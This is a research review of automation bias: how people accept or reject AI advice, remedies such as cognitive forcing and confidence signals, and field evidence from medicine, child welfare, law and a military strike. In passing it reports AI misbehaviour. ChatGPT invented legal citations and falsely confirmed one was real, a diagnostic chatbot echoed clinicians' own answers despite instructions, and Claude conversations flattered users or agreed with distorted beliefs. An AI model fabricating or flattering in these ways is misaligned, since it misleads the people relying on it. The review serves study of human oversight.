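Fairly consistent evidence suggests that people are less likely to take AI advice when they are confident. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 440 people predicted how much money another player had given them. Among people whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those who were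 unsure moved towards advice labelled as AI, compared with 14% of those who were sure. These people were right to rely on the advice more when they were unsure. When confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, it made less difference to whether people took the advice.

People rely more on advice when a task is harder, whether the advice comes from a human or an AI. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by 3.5 percentage points with AI advice and 4.1 points with human advice. This was reasonable, because the researchers had hidden one of the features participants needed to identify the aircraft.

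The effect of stakes is harder to study because people who misjudge a vignette face no serious consequences. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to act on it, and minded AI advice less when the decision mattered little to them personally. Small payments for accuracy also reduced deference in the film-question experiments. Higher stakes may therefore protect people from bad advice but also make them reject some good advice.

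Expertise can affect both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* notes that algorithm aversion is often stronger among experts. In the mammography study, however, experience seems to have made radiologists more discerning without making them more distrustful. The findings may differ because some experts examine each piece of advice while others distrust the source as a whole.

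In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned whether their answers had been right. When people got both explanations and this feedback, they tended to do better with the AI than the better of the two did alone, by about 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than that baseline by 0.31. No study had randomly assigned people to get feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap.

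Dietvorst's work suggests that feedback could backfire as a remedy, because seeing the AI's mistakes could drive people away from a good adviser. But feedback also shows people their own mistakes and which kinds of case the AI gets wrong. Most of the other conditions in the table make people more or less willing to take advice in general, so they reduce one error but increase the other. Only skill at the task and the chance to learn where the AI fails seem able to reduce both.

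## What makes people check AI advice more carefully?

To judge a remedy, we need to know how it changes people's responses to both good and bad advice. Many tests measured only one of these responses or averaged the two.

| Remedy | How it should work | Tests with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | People have to think before they can accept advice | Several experiments, with mixed results |
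| Deciding first | People have their own answer to compare with the AI's | Experiments, including a trial with clinicians |
| Confidence signals | People learn which advice needs a second look | A trial with physicians and some experiments |
| Explanations | People can check the AI's reasoning | Many experiments, with mixed results |
| Warnings and AI literacy | People learn that the AI makes mistakes | Experiments on warnings, but little on courses |
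| Accountability | People have a reason to check | Small payments; the main evidence is from older automation |
| Reliance drills | Staff practise catching planted errors | None so far, only a proposal |

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept advice. The idea came from medicine, where examples include checklists and a "time-out" before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the cases.

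Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. These three forcing designs did about equally well, so the table combines them.

| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
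| Correct when the AI was right (worked out from the rows above) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing designs reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did far worse than people who had no AI. Overall, people using forcing designs were no more accurate than those who saw the suggestion immediately, apparently because they also used good advice less.

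On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance, but even without it, forcing would raise overall accuracy by only about one point with such a reliable AI.

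The workers rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not as more mentally demanding. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing may mostly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people got the whole task right, including the replacement, in 2% of cases without forcing and 11% with it. For everyone else, the figure rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups gained about equally on the simpler measure in the table.

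Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, mentions an experiment in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations. The 373 participants were judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer pieces of work. In the study, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts written by GPT-4o, with planted errors in three of the five tasks. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would change if a step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither.

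People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore shows that one exercise worked better than the other, but not that either worked better than no exercise. People rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so their ratings were a poor guide to which exercise worked better.

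The adjusted results are harder to interpret because, as published, they conflict with the raw results. Participants who identified assumptions were the most accurate group in the raw results but the least accurate in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants. In the same model, people did better on tasks with errors than on tasks without, which is also the opposite of the raw results. An outcome coded backwards would produce both reversals.

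Interrupting people only when they seem too trusting may help. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forcing people to pause when their trust in the AI was high reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown when trust was low, did not get people to accept more good advice. Targeting pauses this way saves time, but it requires measuring users' trust in the AI, which few workplaces do.

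### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who see the AI's diagnosis first may never think of another, but they will notice a difference if they have already written down their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues), the trial with 70 clinicians mentioned earlier, tested whether the order matters. It randomly assigned 27 clinicians to see a GPT-4 system's analysis before giving their own, and 43 to answer first and then revise.

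| | AI first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the clinician's initial ones | 3% of sampled cases | 48% of sampled cases |

The difference in overall scores could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of clinician first to 7.6 in favour of AI first). The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points but not one of 3. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher than those who decided first. Clinicians who decided first may therefore have benefited less from good advice.

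One reason may be that the clinicians' answers influenced the AI's. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system, and its "independent" analysis tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. If a doctor writes "pneumonia" and the AI agrees, the doctor may feel reassured even though the AI is partly repeating the doctor's own answer. A hospital could avoid this by having the doctor commit to an answer first and withholding it from the AI until the AI has given its own.

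Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors, and the AI did well by itself, so the trial is a better test of the downsides of deciding first than of whether it protects against bad advice. When clinicians answered first, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. We can't tell whether deciding first limited how often scores fell, because we have no way to compare those 12 cases with cases where the AI's answer came first.

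The extra time was modest, at 57 seconds, and not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six clinicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. Nearly everyone in both groups enjoyed using the system, but people who volunteer for a trial of medical AI probably like it more than most people do.

### A traffic light for each diagnosis

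*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, tests a remedy and is by the same researchers who earlier gave physicians a chatbot with planted errors. In the new study, 72 physicians with training in AI each diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The design was partly the same as in the earlier study, but this time both groups got the flawed advice and only one got the nudge.

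The nudge had two parts. One was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. The other was a rating of each recommendation, with a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each stated how confident they were in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
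- orange if it was above that but below 100%
- green only if it was 100%

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to as large as the harm the errors caused in the first trial.

That figure is an average over all six vignettes, and the abstract gives no separate results for right and wrong advice. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was right, it must have raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. If it also made physicians doubt right advice, and lowered scores by 5 points there, the gain on wrong advice was about 20 points. If it instead made them more confident in right advice, and raised scores by 5 points there, the gain on wrong advice was only about 10. An organisation would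 want to know which happened, because most advice from a useful system will be right.

A higher score also doesn't prove that the physicians became more careful. A red light signals that something is probably wrong, so they may have partly deferred to the light instead of to ChatGPT. They still had to work out the right diagnosis themselves, but they didn't have to spot the error unprompted.

If the light misses too many errors, it can be worse than having no light. Suppose ChatGPT makes 10 errors in 100 cases, and doctors with no light catch 5 of them. Suppose also that doctors with the light correct every error marked red but accept everything else. If the light turns red for 8 of the 10 errors, only 2 get through. If it turns red for 4, then 6 get through, one more than with no light.

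The trial probably tested the light under favourable conditions. The researchers had inserted the errors, so a capable LLM could often detect that they didn't belong. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models might make the same ones because they were trained on similar text. All three could give the same wrong diagnosis a high confidence rating. Reserving green for complete confidence should make false reassurance rarer, but doctors might come to treat orange as approval too.

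The trial tested the two parts together, so it can't show which of them helped. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) gives a reason to favour the light. It describes a study in which 272 people received information about an AI's performance in one of five ways. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing its results on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. This kind of signal should be more trustworthy because it relies on past results instead of an LLM's assessment of its own reliability. It would be least useful for rare diseases, where there are few similar cases.

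### When do explanations help?

Many people seem to take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, instead of examining the explanation to see where the AI went wrong. In the used-car experiment described earlier, people who saw more detailed assessments and explanations accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis also note that studies have often reported that explanations cause overreliance.

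Explanations work better when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only under that condition. If an AI gives only its answer, such as the third exit, you have to solve the maze yourself to check it. If it also draws the route, you only have to see whether the line crosses a wall.

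According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people check AI advice when checking is easy enough or worthwhile enough compared with trusting the AI. Paying people more for correct answers should therefore have much the same effect as giving them a clearer explanation.

Making AI advice easy to check doesn't always make people check it. In the meal experiment, the AI's explanation included a list of the ingredients it had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the ingredient with the most carbohydrates was missing from the list but visible in the photograph. Comparing the two would have taken a few seconds, but most people didn't do it. Everyone who had the AI also had an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation made things worse.

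An LLM can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong, and checking it may be as hard as solving the problem. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered questions from a law school admission test, then saw GPT-4o's answer and reasoning and could change their own answer. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was wrong. People were right 36% of the time before the advice and 46% after it. They would have scored about 50% by always copying GPT-4o, and 62% by choosing the right answer whenever either they or GPT-4o had given it.

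The researchers also tried three changes to the advice: adding a disclaimer, highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high, and giving the reasoning without stating the answer. None of them significantly improved accuracy. The disclaimer improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice on the law questions, though the researchers doubt a fixed warning would keep working once people had seen it many times. In a second task, estimating the number of objects in a picture, people moved their estimates less towards the advice when it came with a disclaimer or without a final answer, but the estimates were no more accurate.

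Arguments against the AI's answer may be more useful than arguments for it. *Adjust for Trust* found that reliance and accuracy both improved when people were shown supporting explanations while their trust was low and counter-arguments while it was high. This could work well with LLMs, which can generate arguments for either side, but the counter-arguments would also give people good-sounding reasons to reject correct advice.

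### Warnings and training

AI literacy means knowing what AI can do and how it tends to fail. A short warning is the easiest way to teach some of it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments where people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The AI always made the same kind of mistake, which people could have noticed by applying the rule they had learned.

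In the first experiment, with 175 people, some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some were told that it was right 80% of the time, and some were given no figure. The two figures mean the same thing, but people told the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's mistake when they later worked without it. But Vicente and Matute cite earlier research by others in which both wordings made people more cautious and neither worked better.

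A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped in the second experiment, which had 198 people. The third experiment added a group without AI. People with AI support still made more errors than those working alone, even though the warning helped somewhat. People could do this task well unaided, so the AI could add little. With a more useful AI, a warning might also make people less willing to follow good advice.

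The evidence for longer courses is weaker. The physicians in the first trial with planted errors had all taken a course on AI, and the medical students studied by Hayden and colleagues had all heard a lecture on it, so neither study can show what effect the training had. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on diagnosis without AI which suggests that teaching doctors about their biases works less well than interrupting them as they make a decision. Doctors who know about automation bias may still not think of it when they are tired.

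Practice with feedback may work better than instruction. In Wang's study, people made better decisions but didn't report understanding the AI any better, which suggests they learned from seeing how it performed on particular cases rather than from a general explanation of how it worked.

### Accountability

In the cockpit experiment from 2000, students who were held accountable for their accuracy showed less automation bias. Paying people for accuracy also helped in the film-question experiments, but the small bonus in the emissions task made no clear difference.

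Holding people accountable for a decision can backfire if some mistakes are penalised more heavily than others. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research which found that these doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI's diagnosis is wrong and a 40% chance that their own is. The patient is better off if the doctor overrules the AI. But if a court would penalise a mistaken override twice as heavily as a mistake made by following the AI, the doctor's expected penalty is higher for overruling (0.4 × 2 = 0.8) than for following (0.6 × 1 = 0.6). The doctor might therefore follow the AI's advice even after checking it very carefully.

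How carefully people check AI advice depends a good deal on which decisions they have to answer for. If a hospital reviews only the cases in which doctors overruled the AI, it gives them a reason to defer to it, which reviewing a random sample of all decisions would not do.

### Reliance drills

In 2024 Rosco Hunter and colleagues proposed "reliance drills", in which an organisation puts errors into AI advice to see whether staff catch them. Many companies already send their employees fake phishing emails for a similar reason. A hospital might alter one AI report in every few hundred, record whether the doctor objects, and step in before the error can affect a patient.

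Drills with planted errors would measure how many errors staff catch in their own work, which few organisations know. They might also keep people alert, since Parasuraman and Manzey's theory predicts that people become more watchful after they notice a failure. Experiments with planted errors show that the method can reveal overreliance, but nobody appears to have tested whether repeated drills make staff better at catching an AI's real errors.

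The organisation would have to count objections to correct advice as well as errors caught. It would also need many drills to judge an individual, because a doctor who catches 7 of 10 planted errors could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Pooling the results for a whole department would give a more useful figure and might make staff less resentful.

The planted errors would also have to resemble the AI's own mistakes. If they were too obvious, staff would pass the drills and still miss real errors. A drill could harm a patient if the procedures for stepping in failed, so it would be safer to start with simulated or completed cases.

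### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations and disregard or reverse its output.

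The article calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias and able to intervene, but it sets no standard for how many errors they should catch. Vicente and Matute likewise object that current legislation does not define adequate supervision. A provider might try to meet the part about automation bias with a warning and some training, although the evidence that these work is modest.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

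## What is known about real work and long-term use?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that lasted a few hours at most. We can't simply apply their error rates to a hospital or a bank, because experiments differ from daily work in several ways, and some of these differences raise error rates while others lower them.

| Common feature of experiments | Likely effect on the measured bias |
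|---|---|
| Wrong advice is frequent | Exaggerates the total harm, but may hide how seldom people catch a rare error |
| Little depends on the answer | Exaggerates it |
| Sessions are short | Hides it, if people check less as they get used to a system |
| People don't learn whether they were right | Exaggerates it, compared with jobs that give quick feedback |
| People give their own answer first | Hides it |

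The estimates for Qazi's physicians showed that total harm is much smaller when wrong advice is rare. The low stakes in experiments probably matter a good deal too. Ziadeh and Knoche note that paid online workers try to finish many tasks as fast as possible, which gives them a reason to accept whatever is on the screen. Feedback varies more from job to job. A programmer whose AI-written code crashes finds out within minutes. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower defaulted, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An experiment without feedback is therefore fairly realistic for loan officers.

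### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

A software fault once gave social workers false information about children at risk, which researchers could not ethically do on purpose. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help its hotline staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. It turned hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. It also labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", so staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

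The county later discovered that some data had reached the tool incorrectly, often as zeros, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did.

| Cases, by what staff saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory (all) | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
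| Score of 11 to 15, but should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, and correct or should have been lower | about 30% |

There is good evidence that staff avoided omission errors when scores were too low. When a case should have been labelled mandatory, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the score was more than 12 points too low. Their suspicions also tended to be justified. Among investigated cases with scores of 11 to 15, the county later offered services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

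The evidence on commission errors is weaker. Staff investigated 57% of the cases mislabelled as mandatory, compared with 66% of all mandatory cases and about 45% of all calls. Below the highest scores, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with correct scores, so some staff may have deferred to scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't reproduce the fault for calls made before the tool existed, so we don't know how often staff would have investigated the same cases unaided. Needing a supervisor's approval also gave staff a reason to comply even when they disagreed.

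A score counted as "wrong" here if it differed from what the tool should have shown, whether or not it was right about the child. Many of the differences were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff resisted the errors because they could still hear the call and look up the original data, and because they had learned the job without the tool. That last reason may not apply to the county's newer employees.

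In field studies of courts, judges also follow recommendations selectively. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss their trial. The tools had little or no effect on jailing, which experts had expected them to reduce sharply, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed them. Another study looked at sentencing recommendations in Maryland that were incorrect because of human mistakes. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to go along with ones that were too lenient for violent offences. People making serious decisions may resist errors in one direction more than in the other, whether a machine or a person made them.

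### Results from hospitals and offices

Many workplace trials measure whether AI improves results overall, not how people respond when it is wrong. The largest in medicine is probably MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Radiologists read half the women's mammograms with AI support, and the other half had the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

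If the radiologists had become careless about scans that the AI considered safe, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The true rate with AI could still be up to 18% higher than without it, but a large increase in missed cancers is unlikely. This finding is compatible with the much worse result of the mammography experiment, in which inexperienced radiologists got only 20% of cases right when the AI was wrong. Radiologists in the Swedish trial may have repeated some of the AI's errors while it helped them find a larger number of cancers they would otherwise have missed.

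Office experiments have a similar limitation. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, examined how AI changed staff's conversations with customers, not just whether staff accepted individual suggestions. The changes continued after the AI-assisted part of the conversation, but this finding doesn't show how often staff passed on a wrong answer.

### What chatbot logs can reveal

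AI companies have records of what people ask in ordinary life, outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

Researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a person's view of reality, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

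These figures are not rates of automation bias. The AI most often distorted reality by flattering people or agreeing with them. If someone already suspects that their colleagues are spying on them and the chatbot agrees, they haven't given up their own judgment for the machine's. Other cases are closer to automation bias, because people overrode contrary information in the form of their own doubts. Some sent messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

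The low figure for software doesn't mean that programmers check AI code carefully, either. The study filtered out purely technical conversations at the start, and it would not have counted accepting faulty code without reading it as a distortion of someone's values or beliefs.

Logs are good evidence of what people ask for, whether they challenge an answer and how often they come back for another decision, but poor evidence of what they do afterwards. If someone describes a mole to a chatbot, is told that it is harmless and closes the window, the log is the same whether they forget about the mole or see a doctor the next morning. Researchers also need to know whether the answer was right and what the person would have done without it. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief, but they regard this as a minimum because people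 who act on bad advice seldom return to say so.

### The colonoscopy study

The Report's example of declining skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after.

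| Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% of the original rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as "6%", which makes it sound much smaller because most readers would take that to be a relative change. A relative fall of 6% would have left the rate at 26.7%.

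It is less clear that AI caused the fall. The study was observational, and the patients before and after were different people. Budzyń and colleagues still found a clear drop after adjusting for age and sex. But in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they mainly look for growths.

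Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate in examinations with AI was also lower than before the clinics had AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the AI only partly made up for a loss of skill. But a heavier workload, or a change in the kind of patients, would also have lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter most for preventing cancer, hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating in a reply to their critics, published alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

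A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
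|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. This design is stronger in one respect, because it compares the same doctors over many months. But less experienced doctors would normally improve over that time, which could hide some loss of skill. Also, three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

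The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit a change in habits, as Osmani suggests, better than a true loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that the experienced doctors may have gained nothing from the AI partly because they were reluctant to use it, which would be under-reliance in ordinary clinical work.

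### How losing a skill differs from accepting wrong advice

The Polish result doesn't measure automation bias, because the AI was off and the doctors had no advice to accept. In their letter, Van de Sande and colleagues similarly distinguish automation bias, a failure of judgment at the moment of decision, from a slower process in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it for them. The doctors then turn their attention to other things. Van de Sande and colleagues don't consider this change harmful in itself, as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails.

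Each problem can make the other worse. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 polyps, and a doctor who searches the screen independently finds 6 of those 10, so 4 go unseen. If the doctor gets used to waiting for the AI's marks and finds only 4 of the 10, then 6 go unseen. In signal detection terms, the doctor has become less sensitive to the AI's errors. Accepting the AI's output without looking also deprives the doctor of practice, which may reduce that sensitivity further.

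There is some evidence for the start of this process. Zhou describes an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking polyps. But nobody in these studies measured both unaided skill and acceptance of wrong advice over time, so the full cycle remains a plausible theory. As people lose skill, deferring to the AI becomes more reasonable, because they are less likely to be right when they disagree with it, but they also become less useful as a check on its advice.

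### Does overreliance grow over months?

None of the studies described here both followed the same people for months and recorded how often they accepted wrong advice. The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors and measured what they found, but it did not measure which of the AI's mistakes they accepted.

The child welfare data cover about 17 months after the tool was introduced. The investigation rate for the highest-risk cases rose sharply at its introduction, from 58% to 71% overall, and De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the increase as persistent. So the tool's influence did not wear off, but these rates are averages for the whole office and don't show whether individuals became better or worse at spotting faulty scores.

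Sharma and colleagues also looked at about a year of conversations on which users had left feedback. Moderate and severe problems appeared to become more common, especially after May 2025. The researchers did not track individuals, so the rise might reflect growing dependence, a change in the kind of people who leave feedback, or a change in the AI models. Users also gave conversations with these problems a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relies on such ratings could miss the problems or even make them worse.

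The answer could easily differ between jobs, depending on how often people see the system fail. The Report calls for long-term data. A hospital could collect some at little cost by comparing how many of the AI's errors each doctor corrected in the first and twelfth months.

### What incidents prove

In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that the case was. The lawyers still stood by the decisions after the other side and the court questioned whether they existed. This looks like automation bias even on the stricter definition, since the lawyers had contrary information and could have checked the decisions in a legal database in minutes.

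Courts in many countries have since dealt with similar filings. Each case proves that professionals can make this mistake when the stakes are real, which an experiment with online workers can't prove. But a list of cases gives no error rate, because nobody counts how often lawyers catch invented citations before filing. It also overrepresents errors that are easy to discover. An opponent can quickly find that a cited case doesn't exist, but may never notice that an AI has slightly misdescribed a real one.

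It is much harder to say what role AI played in the American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Estimates of the dead range from about 120 children to the 157 people reported by a United Nations mission. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that helps to select and plan strikes. Press accounts of what went wrong differ:

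- In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blame people who were working with outdated information.
- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a *Los Angeles Times* report that investigators found two main failures: the military missed a note from an intelligence analyst about the site, and its computer systems did not share information.
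- According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found that reliance on Palantir's system contributed, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.
- EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

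Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the government had not directly accepted blame or formally released its investigation's findings. The Pentagon had still not released them by late November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quoted former officials as saying that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed but that people may be unable to keep up with them.

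These accounts describe several different failures. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the military's record of it had not. If Maven repeated that record and the people reviewing the target had no other information, they made a terrible mistake because of bad data, and would probably have made the same one with a paper file. The analyst's note was contrary information, but the reviewers could not have discounted it if it was stored in a system they never saw.

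This would be a case of automation bias if the reviewers approved the strike because the software had recommended it, even though they saw signs of a school or could easily have looked for them. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, which is consistent with automation bias, because the bias arises when a machine recommends and a human decides. To settle the question, investigators would need to publish what the reviewers could see, how long they spent on the target and how often they rejected Maven's other recommendations.
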